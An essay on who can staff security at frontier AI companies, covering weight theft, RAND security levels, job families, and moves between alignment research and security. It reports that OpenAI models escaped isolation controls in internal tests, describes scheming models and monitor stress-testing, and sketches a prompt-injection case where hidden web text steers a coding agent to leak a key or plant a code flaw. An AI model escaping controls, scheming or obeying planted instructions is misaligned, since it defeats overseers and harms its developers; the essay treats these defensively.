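# Who Can Secure Frontier AI: Security Professionals, Alignment Researchers and Moves Between the Two Fields

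## Security jobs at frontier AI companies and the two groups who might fill them

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They own things that thieves, spies and saboteurs want, so they employ information security professionals to protect their computer systems and data from unauthorised access, change or disruption. Alignment research is a separate and much younger field. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to notice when the systems do not. Since at least 2019, some people who fear disaster from advanced AI have urged like-minded colleagues to take up security careers, and alignment researchers are an obvious audience for that appeal. Judging the appeal requires some knowledge of what the jobs are and who does them now.

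### What needs protecting, and from whom

Model weights get most of the attention. They are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. RAND (2024), an American research institute whose study of weight theft supplied much of the field's vocabulary, gave money as one reason to steal them. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while someone who already had the weights could run a model of that kind for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief can also remove the developer's safety training, a point that Thiergart (2025) put ahead of the lost money in *Security*, a talk on datacentres and weights. The weights of a large model fill terabytes, so a company can make theft harder by capping how much data leaves the machines that hold them.

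Training methods are much more compact. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that the techniques and design know-how that make models better are spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads. A few lines of code or a short conversation can give one away. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means arranging the work so that few people see a whole secret. This is difficult for a research organisation, where people make progress largely by talking to one another.

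The computing clusters are a target for attackers who want to sabotage a company's work rather than steal it. Thiergart expects the temptation to grow as companies hand more of their research to AI, because a few weeks of spoiled work could decide a race between closely matched rivals. Companies also need to protect their internal AI agents, the models they run on their own systems to write code or do research, and to protect themselves from those agents. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, points out that companies keep internal versions with the safeguards removed, which would be especially dangerous in the wrong hands. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models got around the controls isolating them during internal tests with reduced safeguards and compromised parts of its research infrastructure.

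A developer can copy some of a better model's abilities without a break-in by training its own model on the better model's answers, which is called distillation. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported in September that the NSA, CISA and the FBI say China-based AI companies do this to American models. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of Congress that the new model picks up the original's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

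The attackers range from hobbyists to states. For the top of the range, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years on the job and up to $1 billion. The incidents that have come to light are much humbler. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts several:

- In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system.
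- In March 2026 Anthropic misconfigured a content system and so revealed an unreleased model, Mythos Preview. Later that month the company exposed source code for its Claude Code product by mistake.
- In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview itself through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor.

In July the security startup Hacktron took control of two employee accounts at OpenAI, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026). Hacktron did this without the resources of a state. States may also have tried, and may have succeeded, without the public learning of it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

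### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale grades a system by the strongest attacker it can probably stop. A "zero-day" in the table is a software flaw its maker does not yet know about.

| Level | Attackers a system at this level can probably stop | What the level asks of the security staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Basic ability to respond to an incident |
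| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Qualified people available at all times |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Experience with advanced, persistent attackers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Ability to find zero-days, and authority to put security first |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (RAND claims only that this is plausible) | An active hunt for crucial zero-days, probably with help from national security agencies |

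Each level includes everything below it. RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

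In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier AI companies were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which appeared after the April 2026 breach, put them broadly at SL3. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) relays that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), summarising the same report in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places them below SL3.

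These are outsiders' judgements. Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's story. Anthropic's objection carries less weight because, as Faisal notes, the company had already said in an August risk report that its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-days. The report added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. This admission goes against Anthropic's own interest, and it rules out SL4. "About SL3, possibly a little under" is a fair working assumption for the two companies.

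Companies can improve their security without reaching the next level, so the similar estimates for 2025 and 2026 don't mean that nothing changed. Anthropic, for instance, has adopted one SL4 measure, which allows machines to run only approved programs. It has also partly adopted another, a cap on outgoing data, which it enforces in the network, whereas RAND calls for enforcement in hardware. The pace of AI progress is a greater worry. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the default path, companies will not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. The group aims to make SL5 available as an option by 2028 or 2029, and some of the requirements, such as new buildings and new chips, must be planned years ahead.

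### Six families of security job

Thiergart and colleagues sort the defences into five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain. That division suits a standard, but grouping jobs by occupation is more useful for comparing workers. Six occupational families cover nearly all of the work.

1. Infrastructure and product security engineering. These engineers build and harden the networks, cloud accounts, login systems and software through which staff and customers reach the models. Much of the job consists of reducing the number of people and programs that can touch anything sensitive.
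2. Detection, response and threat intelligence. Analysts watch for signs of an intruder, investigate, and throw the intruder out. Others study the groups likely to attack next.
3. Insider risk and physical security. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. People in this family vet and monitor staff, guard buildings, and plan for bribery, extortion and the job applicant whom a foreign service has sent.
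4. Hardware, datacentre and cryptographic security. Specialists here protect the chips, the racks and the encrypted links between sites. One of their main projects is confidential computing, in which hardware protects the weights even while a model is running.
5. Model-facing security. This covers attacks that pass through a model's inputs, outputs or training data. Examples are prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, and data poisoning, where the attacker plants harmful material in what it learns from.
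6. Security policy and standards. Somebody has to decide which models need which level of protection, write the rules, check that colleagues follow them, and deal with auditors and governments.

Some of the families have much more to do with AI than others. RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and classed only five as specific to AI. Seven involve physical access, including an armed break-in, and five involve exploiting people. Most of the rest would be familiar to a bank's security department. Meserole, from the industry side, similarly says that many of the important controls for frontier AI are basic to all cybersecurity, such as access controls, penetration testing (hiring people to break in) and continuous monitoring.

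RAND's count understates the fifth family because it covers only theft of weights and deliberately leaves out data poisoning and most prompt injection. Those attacks matter a good deal to a company whose agents read untrusted web pages all day, and established practice is not enough to stop them. Meserole grants that a model and the software built around it fail in probabilistic ways that traditional security never had to handle. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that companies screen all outside data for hidden attacks before it enters a protected network, but concede that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably against a sophisticated attacker. The fifth family therefore needs research, while the other five mostly need people who can apply known methods unusually well, though the hardware family also needs some invention.

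### The two groups

Security is a large, established profession. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, estimated the global workforce at 5.5 million in 2024. Most of these people protect organizations such as hospitals, shops and ministries, and have never knowingly faced a foreign intelligence service. RAND found that even some senior security experts were unfamiliar with certain tools available to the richest states, or assumed the tools could not work. The workforce relevant to SL4 and SL5 is therefore a small fraction of the 5.5 million, though nobody seems to have a good estimate of its size.

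An infrastructure security engineer spends most weeks reviewing other people's designs and code, removing unused permissions, chasing teams that have not installed updates, and negotiating with product managers who want to launch soon. A detection analyst works through alerts, most of them false, and takes turns on call at night. Emergencies do happen, but much of the skill lies in doing dull work thoroughly across a very large system, because one forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server can undo much of the security work done elsewhere. RAND also stresses thoroughness at SL2, where its main concern is that no blind spot goes unattended.

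Alignment research employs at most several thousand people. This estimate is rough because the field has no licence or certificate, and many of its members have job titles, such as "research engineer", that don't show they work on alignment. Any count also depends on whether it includes students, policy researchers, and company staff who spend half their time on something else.

An alignment researcher's week looks more like a scientist's. A researcher who suspects that a model behaves well only when it appears to be under observation might design a test for this, or train a small model to have exactly that fault (called a model organism) and see whether existing methods catch it. The researcher then runs the experiment many times, reads a lot of transcripts and writes up the results. Other researchers do interpretability, working out from a model's internal numbers how it reaches its answers.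 A failed experiment sets an alignment researcher back two weeks, while a security engineer's failure may go unnoticed for years before the company discovers that it has lost its most valuable asset.

The two groups already meet at work, mostly because security professionals protect the systems that alignment researchers use. Thiergart and colleagues include interpretability among the few activities that need direct access to the weights, so under their standard interpretability researchers would work inside the most restricted part of the network. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies consider securing some internal models more tightly, including the model organisms that alignment teams create. Alignment researchers therefore know the protected systems well as users, which is quite different from knowing how to defend them.

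If everyone in the alignment field, generously estimated at 5,000 people, switched to security tomorrow, the world's security workforce would grow by less than a tenth of one per cent and alignment research would stop. Any case for moving therefore has to rest on the fact that the teams at a handful of companies are small compared with the whole profession, so a few suitable people might make a large difference in some of the six families, though none in others. In 2025, Thiergart advised AI security specialists and governance researchers to join a frontier company's security team if they could. It is harder to say whether the same advice suits alignment researchers. Does moving them into these six families make frontier AI more secure than it would otherwise have been?

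## Which alignment skills carry over to which security jobs

How much a researcher helps after moving into security depends largely on how much of the job they can do. Skill transfer is the share of a job's tasks that a newcomer can do unsupervised. If a job consists of ten tasks of similar weight and the newcomer can do three of them alone, skill transfer is 30%. Tasks that need supervision don't count because checking them takes up the time of senior engineers, whom the company is short of.

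The percentage can mislead, because some tasks are worth more than others. Someone who can do nine-tenths of a night-shift job but cannot deal with an intruder cannot take the night shift. It therefore helps to know what kind of skill is missing:

- Tools and knowledge, such as how cloud permissions work or how companies train a model. People can learn most of this from courses, books and practice systems.
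- Adversarial habits of thought. Some people look at a new system and immediately start wondering how somebody could abuse it.
- Experience of live operations, meaning that a person has kept a real system running while others depended on it, including on the day it went wrong.

Nobody seems to have measured how well skills transfer between alignment research and security, so the best available evidence is the requirements in job advertisements. These are partly wish lists, and Anthropic urges people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement. Still, the same requirements recur across many posts at two companies, which makes them a fair guide to the skill gaps that worry the people hiring.

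### The six families, one by one

The engineers who most directly guard model weights work in infrastructure security. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) requires at least eight years of software engineering and deep security expertise. Applicants should understand identity systems (how a person or machine proves who it is), cryptography, the handling of passwords and keys, and the security features of Kubernetes, software for running programs across a large cluster. An alignment researcher usually writes good Python and has used such a cluster every day. This experience has some value, because someone who has launched hundreds of training runs knows which restrictions will stop the work and which ones colleagues will quietly get around. But few researchers have designed a login system or operated a service that a whole company relies on.

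Application security jobs in the same family are more open. Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025) lists seven years' experience as a preference and sets no minimum. The team secures agents that run code, act with other people's credentials and read untrusted text, and it has little established practice to follow. It leaves much of the routine work to Claude, Anthropic's own model, which analyses code, drafts fixes and makes the first pass through bug reports from outsiders. The human engineers reason about whole systems and decide what matters. This division of work favours researchers a little, because they are used to working with models and can now get a model to supply the tool knowledge they lack. However, the work left to humans is mostly judgement, and Anthropic looks for that in people who have found bugs in real systems and built software that lasted. Researchers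 cannot easily enter as managers either, because Anthropic wants the manager of a cloud security team to have four years' experience managing security engineers as well as five years of hands-on work.

Detection and response jobs have the broadest entry requirements. For its *Security Engineer, Detection & Response* role, Anthropic accepts either five years of detection or incident work or three years of software engineering, and for the engineers security experience is only a plus. Many alignment researchers have three years of engineering experience. But Anthropic also lists handling incidents as part of a team, familiarity with the tools that collect logs and monitor staff computers, and a place on the on-call rota, and researchers typically have no experience of these.

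Machine learning matters more for the engineers who build detection systems. Anthropic wants some of them to create software that learns normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Even a detector that wrongly flags only one event in a thousand raises 10,000 false alarms a day if it checks ten million log entries. A researcher who has evaluated classifiers will see that problem at once, but choosing which 50 alarms an analyst should look at takes somebody who has worked through such a queue. Anthropic asks for seven years of software engineering with a focus on areas such as security, so it evidently wants both kinds of experience. Threat intelligence also overlaps with alignment work. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* pursues people who misuse the company's models as well as people who attack its systems. Alignment researchers who have read thousands of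 transcripts could recognise some of the misuse, though they would know little about the groups behind it.

Insider risk and physical security have the least in common with alignment research. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* role requires five to eight years in corporate investigations or a related field, including three to five years of conducting investigative interviews. OpenAI's *Security Engineer* role for insider threats is more technical, and requires five years in detection or insider risk and experience leading incident response. OpenAI's *Protective Intelligence & Threat Analyst* assesses threats to executives, offices and company travel, and needs about five years in the field. Alignment researchers can contribute only their sense of what behavior is unusual. For example, an investigator from a bank may not know that an interpretability researcher who downloads a model's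 internal activations at midnight usually has a good reason. But the investigator can ask a trusted researcher about this, so the company doesn't need to hire one for the role.

Hardware security is closer to research than the other established job families are. OpenAI's *Security Researcher, Trusted Computing and Cryptography*, for example, leads an investigation instead of running a service, though the company also wants somebody eligible for a security clearance. Specialists in this family need to know how processors isolate one program from another, how a machine proves that it started up with the right software, and how secrets leak through timing or power use. Alignment researchers use the same chips to run experiments, so they can tell a hardware team how much slowdown a training run will tolerate. Some also have the mathematics to learn cryptography properly, but all except the few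 who previously worked in chip design or cryptography would have to learn the subject as beginners.

Model-facing security is the best fit of the six for alignment researchers, but the advertised jobs mostly require conventional security skills. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security* requires deep expertise in isolation (confining a program to an environment it cannot leave), hands-on network security experience, and thorough knowledge of at least one big cloud provider. Familiarity with AI security problems is listed as nice to have. AI knowledge is closer to essential for OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products*, who attacks the company's own agents to find their weaknesses. Applicants should have found and fixed flaws such as prompt injection and the "confused deputy", in which an attacker tricks a program into using its own privileges on the attacker's behalf. They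 also need seven years of penetration testing or similar work.

Two other OpenAI posts, both in safety research, suit researchers better. *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* and *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats* (2026) are on the Preparedness team, which measures dangerous abilities in new models and prepares safeguards against them. The agent-threats researcher works out how a future AI agent inside the company could compromise it, designs controls that take a long time to build, and tests them with agent evaluations and penetration tests. OpenAI sets no minimum years of experience for this post, but it asks for deep technical skill in security and modern infrastructure and lists deep familiarity with the AI stack only as a bonus.

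Alignment skills carry over to some jobs in security policy and standards better than to others. In 2026, OpenAI's careers page listed openings for three programme managers in governance, risk and compliance: one for audits, one for checks on products as they develop, and one for US government rules. These managers need to know what auditors accept as proof and what a given control costs to maintain, and alignment research teaches neither. Work on technical standards for future models suits alignment researchers better. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Member of Technical Staff, Security / Engineering / Research* describes a post at an organisation called Security Level 5 that combines datacentre architecture, attacks on training infrastructure, and work with companies and governments on standards. A researcher could help decide which models need the strictest protection, or explain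 how a rule would affect ordinary experiments, but somebody else would have to design the datacentre.

### What security professionals lack

Many security professionals have never trained a model, and models fail in different ways from conventional software. A conventional software flaw is usually in a specific piece of code, and once an engineer fixes it, the same attack stops working. When a model follows a malicious instruction, there is no faulty line of code to fix. The attack may work on three attempts in a hundred, fail for a week, and work again after the next round of training. A model trained to refuse known attacks can still be vulnerable to reworded ones, and a filter that catches every example in the test set may miss attacks that don't resemble those examples. Engineers used to complete fixes can make the mistake of dismissing a 3% success rate as noise or demanding a guarantee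 that nobody can give.

Employers seem willing to accept this gap. For one post on training models in cybersecurity, Anthropic requires security expertise and "interest or experience in training safe AI models", so a security expert could meet the second requirement through interest alone. None of the security advertisements described above allows interest in place of security experience, although Anthropic's detection post comes close for software engineers. According to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the company's technical staff had no machine-learning experience before they joined. Employers outside the frontier companies also recruit from the security profession. Geller (2026), in *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance*, reports that SANS, a security training company, found businesses looking for hundreds of AI security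 specialists and mapped the routes into those jobs from traditional security careers.

A sufficient explanation is that frontier AI companies already employ many people who understand models, so AI knowledge adds less to a security team at Anthropic than it would to one at a hospital. A security engineer who is puzzled by a model can ask a colleague. A researcher on the security team can ask for help too, but from a smaller and busier group, and some of the questions will come up at night, during an intrusion. Machine learning may also be easier to pick up than security, but the advertisements cannot establish that, and how long each kind of retraining takes is a separate question.

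The table rates skill transfer for a typical alignment researcher with no security background. The ratings are judgements based on the job advertisements, and a particular researcher's history could easily change them.

| Job family | What the researcher brings | What is missing | Skill transfer | What an outside security professional has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and product security | Python; daily use of clusters; knowledge of how researchers work | Identity systems, key management, years of running services | Low; moderate for securing agents | What training runs and agents need access to |
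| Detection, response and threat intelligence | Statistics of rare events; building tools with models | Incident handling, log tools, on-call experience | Low; moderate for building detectors | What normal research activity looks like |
| Insider risk and physical security | A sense of which researcher behaviour is odd | Investigations, interviewing, protective work | Very low | How research teams share code and data |
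| Hardware, datacentre and cryptographic security | Experimental method; sometimes strong mathematics | Chips, firmware, cryptography | Low | The demands of very large training runs |
| Model-facing security | How models are trained, tested and fooled | Isolation, networks, cloud security, penetration testing | Moderate; highest in research posts | Why models fail unpredictably and resist clean fixes |
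| Security policy and standards | Judgement about which models are dangerous; clear writing | Audit practice, cost of controls | Low for compliance; moderate for technical standards | Which AI abilities change the threat |

### How often employers want both

A researcher might hope that companies are looking for people who combine the two fields. Figures from one job board suggest that this is unusual. The board belongs to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do a lot of good, and alignment researchers are among its natural users. Between March 2023 and March 2026 it carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, each with tags for the main skills involved. Six AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek) accounted for 645 of them:

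| Tag | Share of the 645 postings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 48.7% | 314 |
| Software engineering | 39.2% | 253 |
| Research | 37.1% | 239 |
| Both security and software engineering | 20% | 129 |
| Both security and research | 8% | 52 |

Only 52 of the postings had both the research and information security tags, though about 116 would have if the two turned up independently of each other. Of the security postings, 41% also had the software engineering tag and 17% had the research tag. Part of the shortfall may come from the tagging, because most postings get only one or two tags and a second skill can easily be left out. But the tags can show an overlap, as they do in universities, where 32 of the 45 information security postings also had the research tag. So security research exists as a profession, but AI companies mostly advertise for people to build and run defences.

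The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had 215 postings on the board. Despite the institute's name, the most common tags on its postings were research (54.4%), policy (39.1%) and software engineering (33%). The institute mostly studies the dangers of other organisations' models, so an alignment researcher can work on "AI security" there with little of the knowledge that Anthropic expects of people who protect its model weights. Counting every job at an employer with "security" in its name would therefore overestimate how many security jobs are open to researchers.

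The 48.7% figure overstates security's share of all jobs at AI companies, because the board lists only jobs that its staff think could do a lot of good and leaves out work on making frontier models more capable. At one stage, the staff narrowed the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, which is a small fraction of what the company advertises. The board's selection also leaves out most of the research that the companies do.

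The mix of jobs looks very different when every vacancy is counted. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026. Sales and related work was the largest category, at 31% and 28%. Epoch gives no figure for security, but OpenAI's careers page listed 33 of 818 openings under Security and 5 under Corporate Security, for a rough total of 4.6%. That is about a tenth of the share on the 80,000 Hours board. The true figure is slightly higher because a few more security jobs sit in other teams, such as hardware and consumer devices.

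A reader of the board might conclude that AI companies want security skills more often than research skills, and at OpenAI this holds for the kinds of work the board covers. The later careers page listed 38 openings in the two security teams and 15 in the Alignment and Safety Systems teams. The order probably reverses when all research is counted, since research made up 7% of openings in March and security made up 4.6% on the later page. All these counts are imprecise measures of hiring because, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, a single posting may lead to ten hires or to none.

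Agent security jobs suit alignment researchers best, but they are a small part of the hiring. Of the 33 openings in OpenAI's Security team, one was for agent security, six were for privacy work, and three were the compliance posts mentioned above.

### Do alignment researchers already have a "security mindset"?

Skill lists may undervalue alignment researchers. The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the phrase "security mindset" for the habit of seeing how somebody could make a thing fail. While most engineers ask how a system will work, people with this mindset ask what happens if a user lies, if two harmless features combine badly, or if an attacker controls the component that everyone trusts.

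A good deal of alignment research consists of anticipating intelligent opponents, which security also depends on. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* describes an OpenAI post whose holder stress-tests monitoring systems against scheming, meaning that a model pretends to cooperate while pursuing aims of its own. To do this well, a researcher has to imagine a clever opponent who knows about the monitor and behaves accordingly. The argument for moving these researchers into security jobs is that they already have this habit of mind, which takes longer to form than knowledge of a particular cloud service, and can learn the rest.

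The argument has some support, because security professionals can lack imagination. RAND found that senior security experts assumed certain tools of the richest states could not work. An outsider who takes strange attacks seriously could be useful among them. OpenAI's agent-threats job directly calls for that mindset. Nobody has much experience defending a company against its own AI agents, so whoever does the job has to reason about attacks that have not happened yet.

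However, imagining attacks is different from running defences. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to find the many ways in, close the ones that matter, and keep them closed as colleagues change the system every day. The job advertisements reflect this, even for roles where one would expect pure attackers. OpenAI wants its offensive security engineer to have a record of fixing flaws in complex code as well as finding them. Anthropic's application security team sets a hands-on test in threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how, but the test is for people who already ship production software.

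Experience also teaches people which threats to address first. An imaginative newcomer may spend a month on a method of reading secrets from a processor's power use while a former contractor can still log in. Intruders reportedly reached Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a contractor's access, a route that is easy to foresee. Someone can stop that kind of attack by reviewing the list of people with access every week, even when nothing has changed.

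The adversaries differ too. A researcher who studies a scheming model usually owns the model, can run it a thousand times, and can restore an earlier copy after a mistake. A human intruder breaks in once, deletes the logs and adapts to the defenders' response. Many alignment researchers also do little adversarial work. Someone who has spent three years studying how a model represents numbers may be excellent at it but never have thought about how to attack a system.

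The mindset argument therefore holds only for alignment researchers who test monitors and safeguards. Their mindset gives them a real advantage in threat modelling and in designing defences against AI agents, but it helps them very little in detection, investigations or the daily upkeep of infrastructure, where they mainly lack experience of live operations.

### Two applicants and two posts

Suppose an interpretability researcher and a cloud security engineer both apply for Anthropic's detection post and OpenAI's agent security post. The researcher has four years' experience, writes good code, and knows how models process text, but has never been on call. The engineer has never trained a model but has spent six years securing cloud systems, including regular turns on call.

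The six main duties of the detection post are leading incident response, building tools, writing detections and instructions for responders, reviewing past responses, working with other teams, and being on call. The researcher could build tools and work with other teams without supervision, a skill transfer of two in six (33%). The engineer could do everything except perhaps lead a complicated investigation into an employee, a skill transfer of five in six (83%).

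Suppose an alert at two in the morning shows a research account copying 300 gigabytes out of the storage that holds model weights. The alignment researcher is better placed to interpret this, because a saved copy of a half-trained model can easily be that size and colleagues often move one before a deadline. The security engineer knows how to check which machine is using the account, cut off its access without destroying evidence, and decide whom to wake. The company loses a night's work if the engineer mistakes a colleague's innocent copying for theft, but it may lose the model if the researcher mishandles a real theft. Anthropic should therefore hire the engineer and make sure the engineer can call the researcher for help.

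On paper, the agent security post favours the engineer, although one would expect it to favour the researcher. It has four duties: designing controls for agents, building tools to strengthen agent monitoring, working with other teams, and shaping strategy and standards. The engineer can do the first three alone but needs to learn how models fail to do the fourth well. The researcher can work with other teams and could do a good part of the monitoring with help, but cannot design the network and identity controls. By the strict definition, the engineer covers 75% of the duties and the researcher 25%. The engineer also meets every requirement on OpenAI's list except AI security experience, which is optional.

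One attack shows why OpenAI might rank them that way, and a subtler version shows where the ranking fails. In the first, a company's coding agent reads a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send out a secret key. Even if the instruction fools the model completely, the attack fails because the engineer has made sure that the agent never holds the key and can contact only approved addresses. In the subtler version, the hidden text tells the agent to put a small flaw into code it has permission to edit. No network rule will stop this, because editing code is the agent's job. The engineer would not know what to do next, but the researcher could build a monitor that checks the model's internals for signs that it is following planted instructions, then test whether the monitor still works when the attacker knows about it.

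The researcher would therefore do better to apply for OpenAI's agent-threats post, which includes agent evaluations and requires no minimum years of experience. An application based on interpretability alone would still be weak. A researcher who had also built sealed environments for testing untrustworthy models would have a much better chance, because that work teaches some of the infrastructure knowledge OpenAI asks for.

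## How long retraining takes and how long its value lasts

A researcher who lacks that infrastructure knowledge can acquire it, and many of the courses are free. The real costs are in time, and they fall on different people:

- Study time is what the newcomer spends on courses, reading and practice systems before starting the job. Alignment research goes undone in the meantime.
- The supervised period runs from the first day of the job until the newcomer can work alone. The employer pays for a whole engineer and gets part of one.
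- Seniors' time is what experienced engineers spend teaching the newcomer and checking the results. Hour for hour it costs the most.

More study doesn't always shorten the supervised period, because newcomers learn to handle intrusions mainly by working on a few with someone who has done it before.

### The advice of 2019

The call for people to pursue security careers goes back to *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, which Zabel and Muehlhauser published in 2019 (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). Both worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder that had been looking since February 2018 for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it supported. The search had failed because good candidates could lead large teams at big technology companies, the job would do little for a career in security, and Open Philanthropy knew too little about the field to judge applicants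 well.

Zabel and Muehlhauser therefore asked technical people who already worried about such risks to consider retraining. They estimated that demand was 3 to 15 people at the time, would more likely than not pass 25 within ten years, and could plausibly pass 75. Their best guess at a training route was a job on a top industry team, such as Google's, or at an intelligence agency, such as America's NSA or Britain's GCHQ. They expected the training to be very challenging and did not know how many people would complete it. They advised readers to switch only if they could accept that they might not find a directly relevant job within a couple of years.

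This route gives the newcomer many senior colleagues to learn from. Bloomfield, who wrote the career review of information security for 80,000 Hours, also recommended spending the first few years among experienced professionals, because small organisations with important missions often have nobody free to teach. But the newcomer spends those years protecting something other than frontier AI.

Demand was at least as high as forecast, and probably higher. In April 2023, 80,000 Hours added information security to the careers it recommends most highly. AI companies had often told its staff that these roles were very important but hard to fill, according to its article *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*. Some years later Chaver, who works for the same funder (now called Coefficient Giving), estimated in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* that about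 120 people had significantly advanced the security of AI infrastructure against extreme risks, equivalent to 40 to 60 working full-time.

The supply of people is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have counted how many followed the 2019 post's advice. One reader commented that it had prompted them to apply for a six-month internal rotation as a security engineer at Google. Chaver still found a shortage of mid-career security engineers with experience at frontier AI companies, the largest cloud providers or national security agencies. Anyone who entered the profession in 2019 and stayed would now have about seven years' experience and be close to what Chaver wants. The advice was good for people who acted on it at once, but someone who starts today won't be mid-career until the early 2030s.

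### Courses and fellowships in 2025 and 2026

Most people now enter AI safety through research fellowships, which pay them to work on a project with a mentor for a few months. A spring 2026 review of the field's talent shortages put the number of people expected to finish such fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500, yet found very few programmes that develop talent for AI security. The programmes that do exist vary in whom they take:

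- Two bootcamps teach security to people from AI. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* advertised a course in London in August 2025 for AI safety researchers and engineers. AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* describes a similar one that requires no security background.
- Several courses teach AI to people from security. *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore call for applications* announced the second run of the London bootcamp, this time for experienced security professionals. *Heron AI Security Fellowship* describes a remote programme in which they join small research teams, and CIAT (2026), a Californian college, teaches a short course towards a commercial certificate.
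- Some research fellowships have security tracks. MATS, a large fellowship programme based mainly in Berkeley, describes its own in MATS's *Systems Security*, and Anthropic has a security stream in its fellows programme.

| Programme | Who can join | Length |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Bootcamp, London | AI safety researchers and engineers, mostly new to security | 4 weeks, full-time |
| Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security | People comfortable with computers; no security background needed | 2 to 6 weeks |
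| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore | Experienced security professionals | 7 days |
| Heron AI Security Fellowship | Experienced security professionals; no AI background needed | 4 months, 8 to 30 hours a week |
| CIAT's certificate course | Experienced security professionals | 5 days |
| MATS systems security track | People with real depth in systems or security; machine learning optional | 10 weeks |
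| Anthropic Fellows, AI security | Strong programmers; experience of breaking into systems is an advantage | 4 months, full-time |

The bootcamps for researchers are serious but broad. On a typical day, AI Security Forum's students hear about a famous break-in, then spend about seven hours building a defence that might have prevented it. The main syllabus lasts ten days. One day is for detection and response, and another covers both incident response and the design of future defences. Graduates have built each defence once, in a laboratory. That should help them judge a proposed design or ask an engineer better questions, but it won't prepare them to be on call.

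The organisers of the AI Security Bootcamp changed their audience within eight months. In Singapore they offered 10 to 12 places to people who already had security skills, explaining that traditional security training did not cover the new risks from AI. Chaver's reading of the shortage also supports this approach. Coefficient Giving wants to fund others who train security engineers in AI risk, and it also pays for career transitions. Heron, which runs the fellowship, specialises in security careers and offers individual guidance.

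None of the bootcamps seems to have published what its graduates went on to do. The fellowships have published better data, though not separately for security. About 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship. Over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. Selection explains some of this success, since many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and people that good might have found such jobs anyway.

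The fellowships also train people for research rather than operations. Anthropic's fellows work mainly on infrastructure outside the company and usually aim to produce a paper. A fellow can finish with an excellent paper on attacks against AI agents without ever having kept a system running for other people.

Fellowships also take a lot of senior people's time. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, almost one mentor per fellow. In several of the systems security streams, mentors schedule about an hour a week, and in one they add two to four hours of working together. Over ten weeks, that is 10 to 50 hours per project, plus messages and reviews of drafts. A company security team would probably have to spend more time on its newcomers, because they work on live systems.

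### People who have moved

Most of the documented moves ended in work that lies between the two fields. Asymmetric Security, a company that applies AI to cyberdefence, has people from both security and machine learning. MATS's *Asymmetric Security* describes a co-founder who investigated major data breaches and later published research on measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The chief scientist, Alex Chan, led the training of AI agents at Salesforce, a software company, and now works on cyberdefence and incident response. Chan came from general machine learning rather than alignment.

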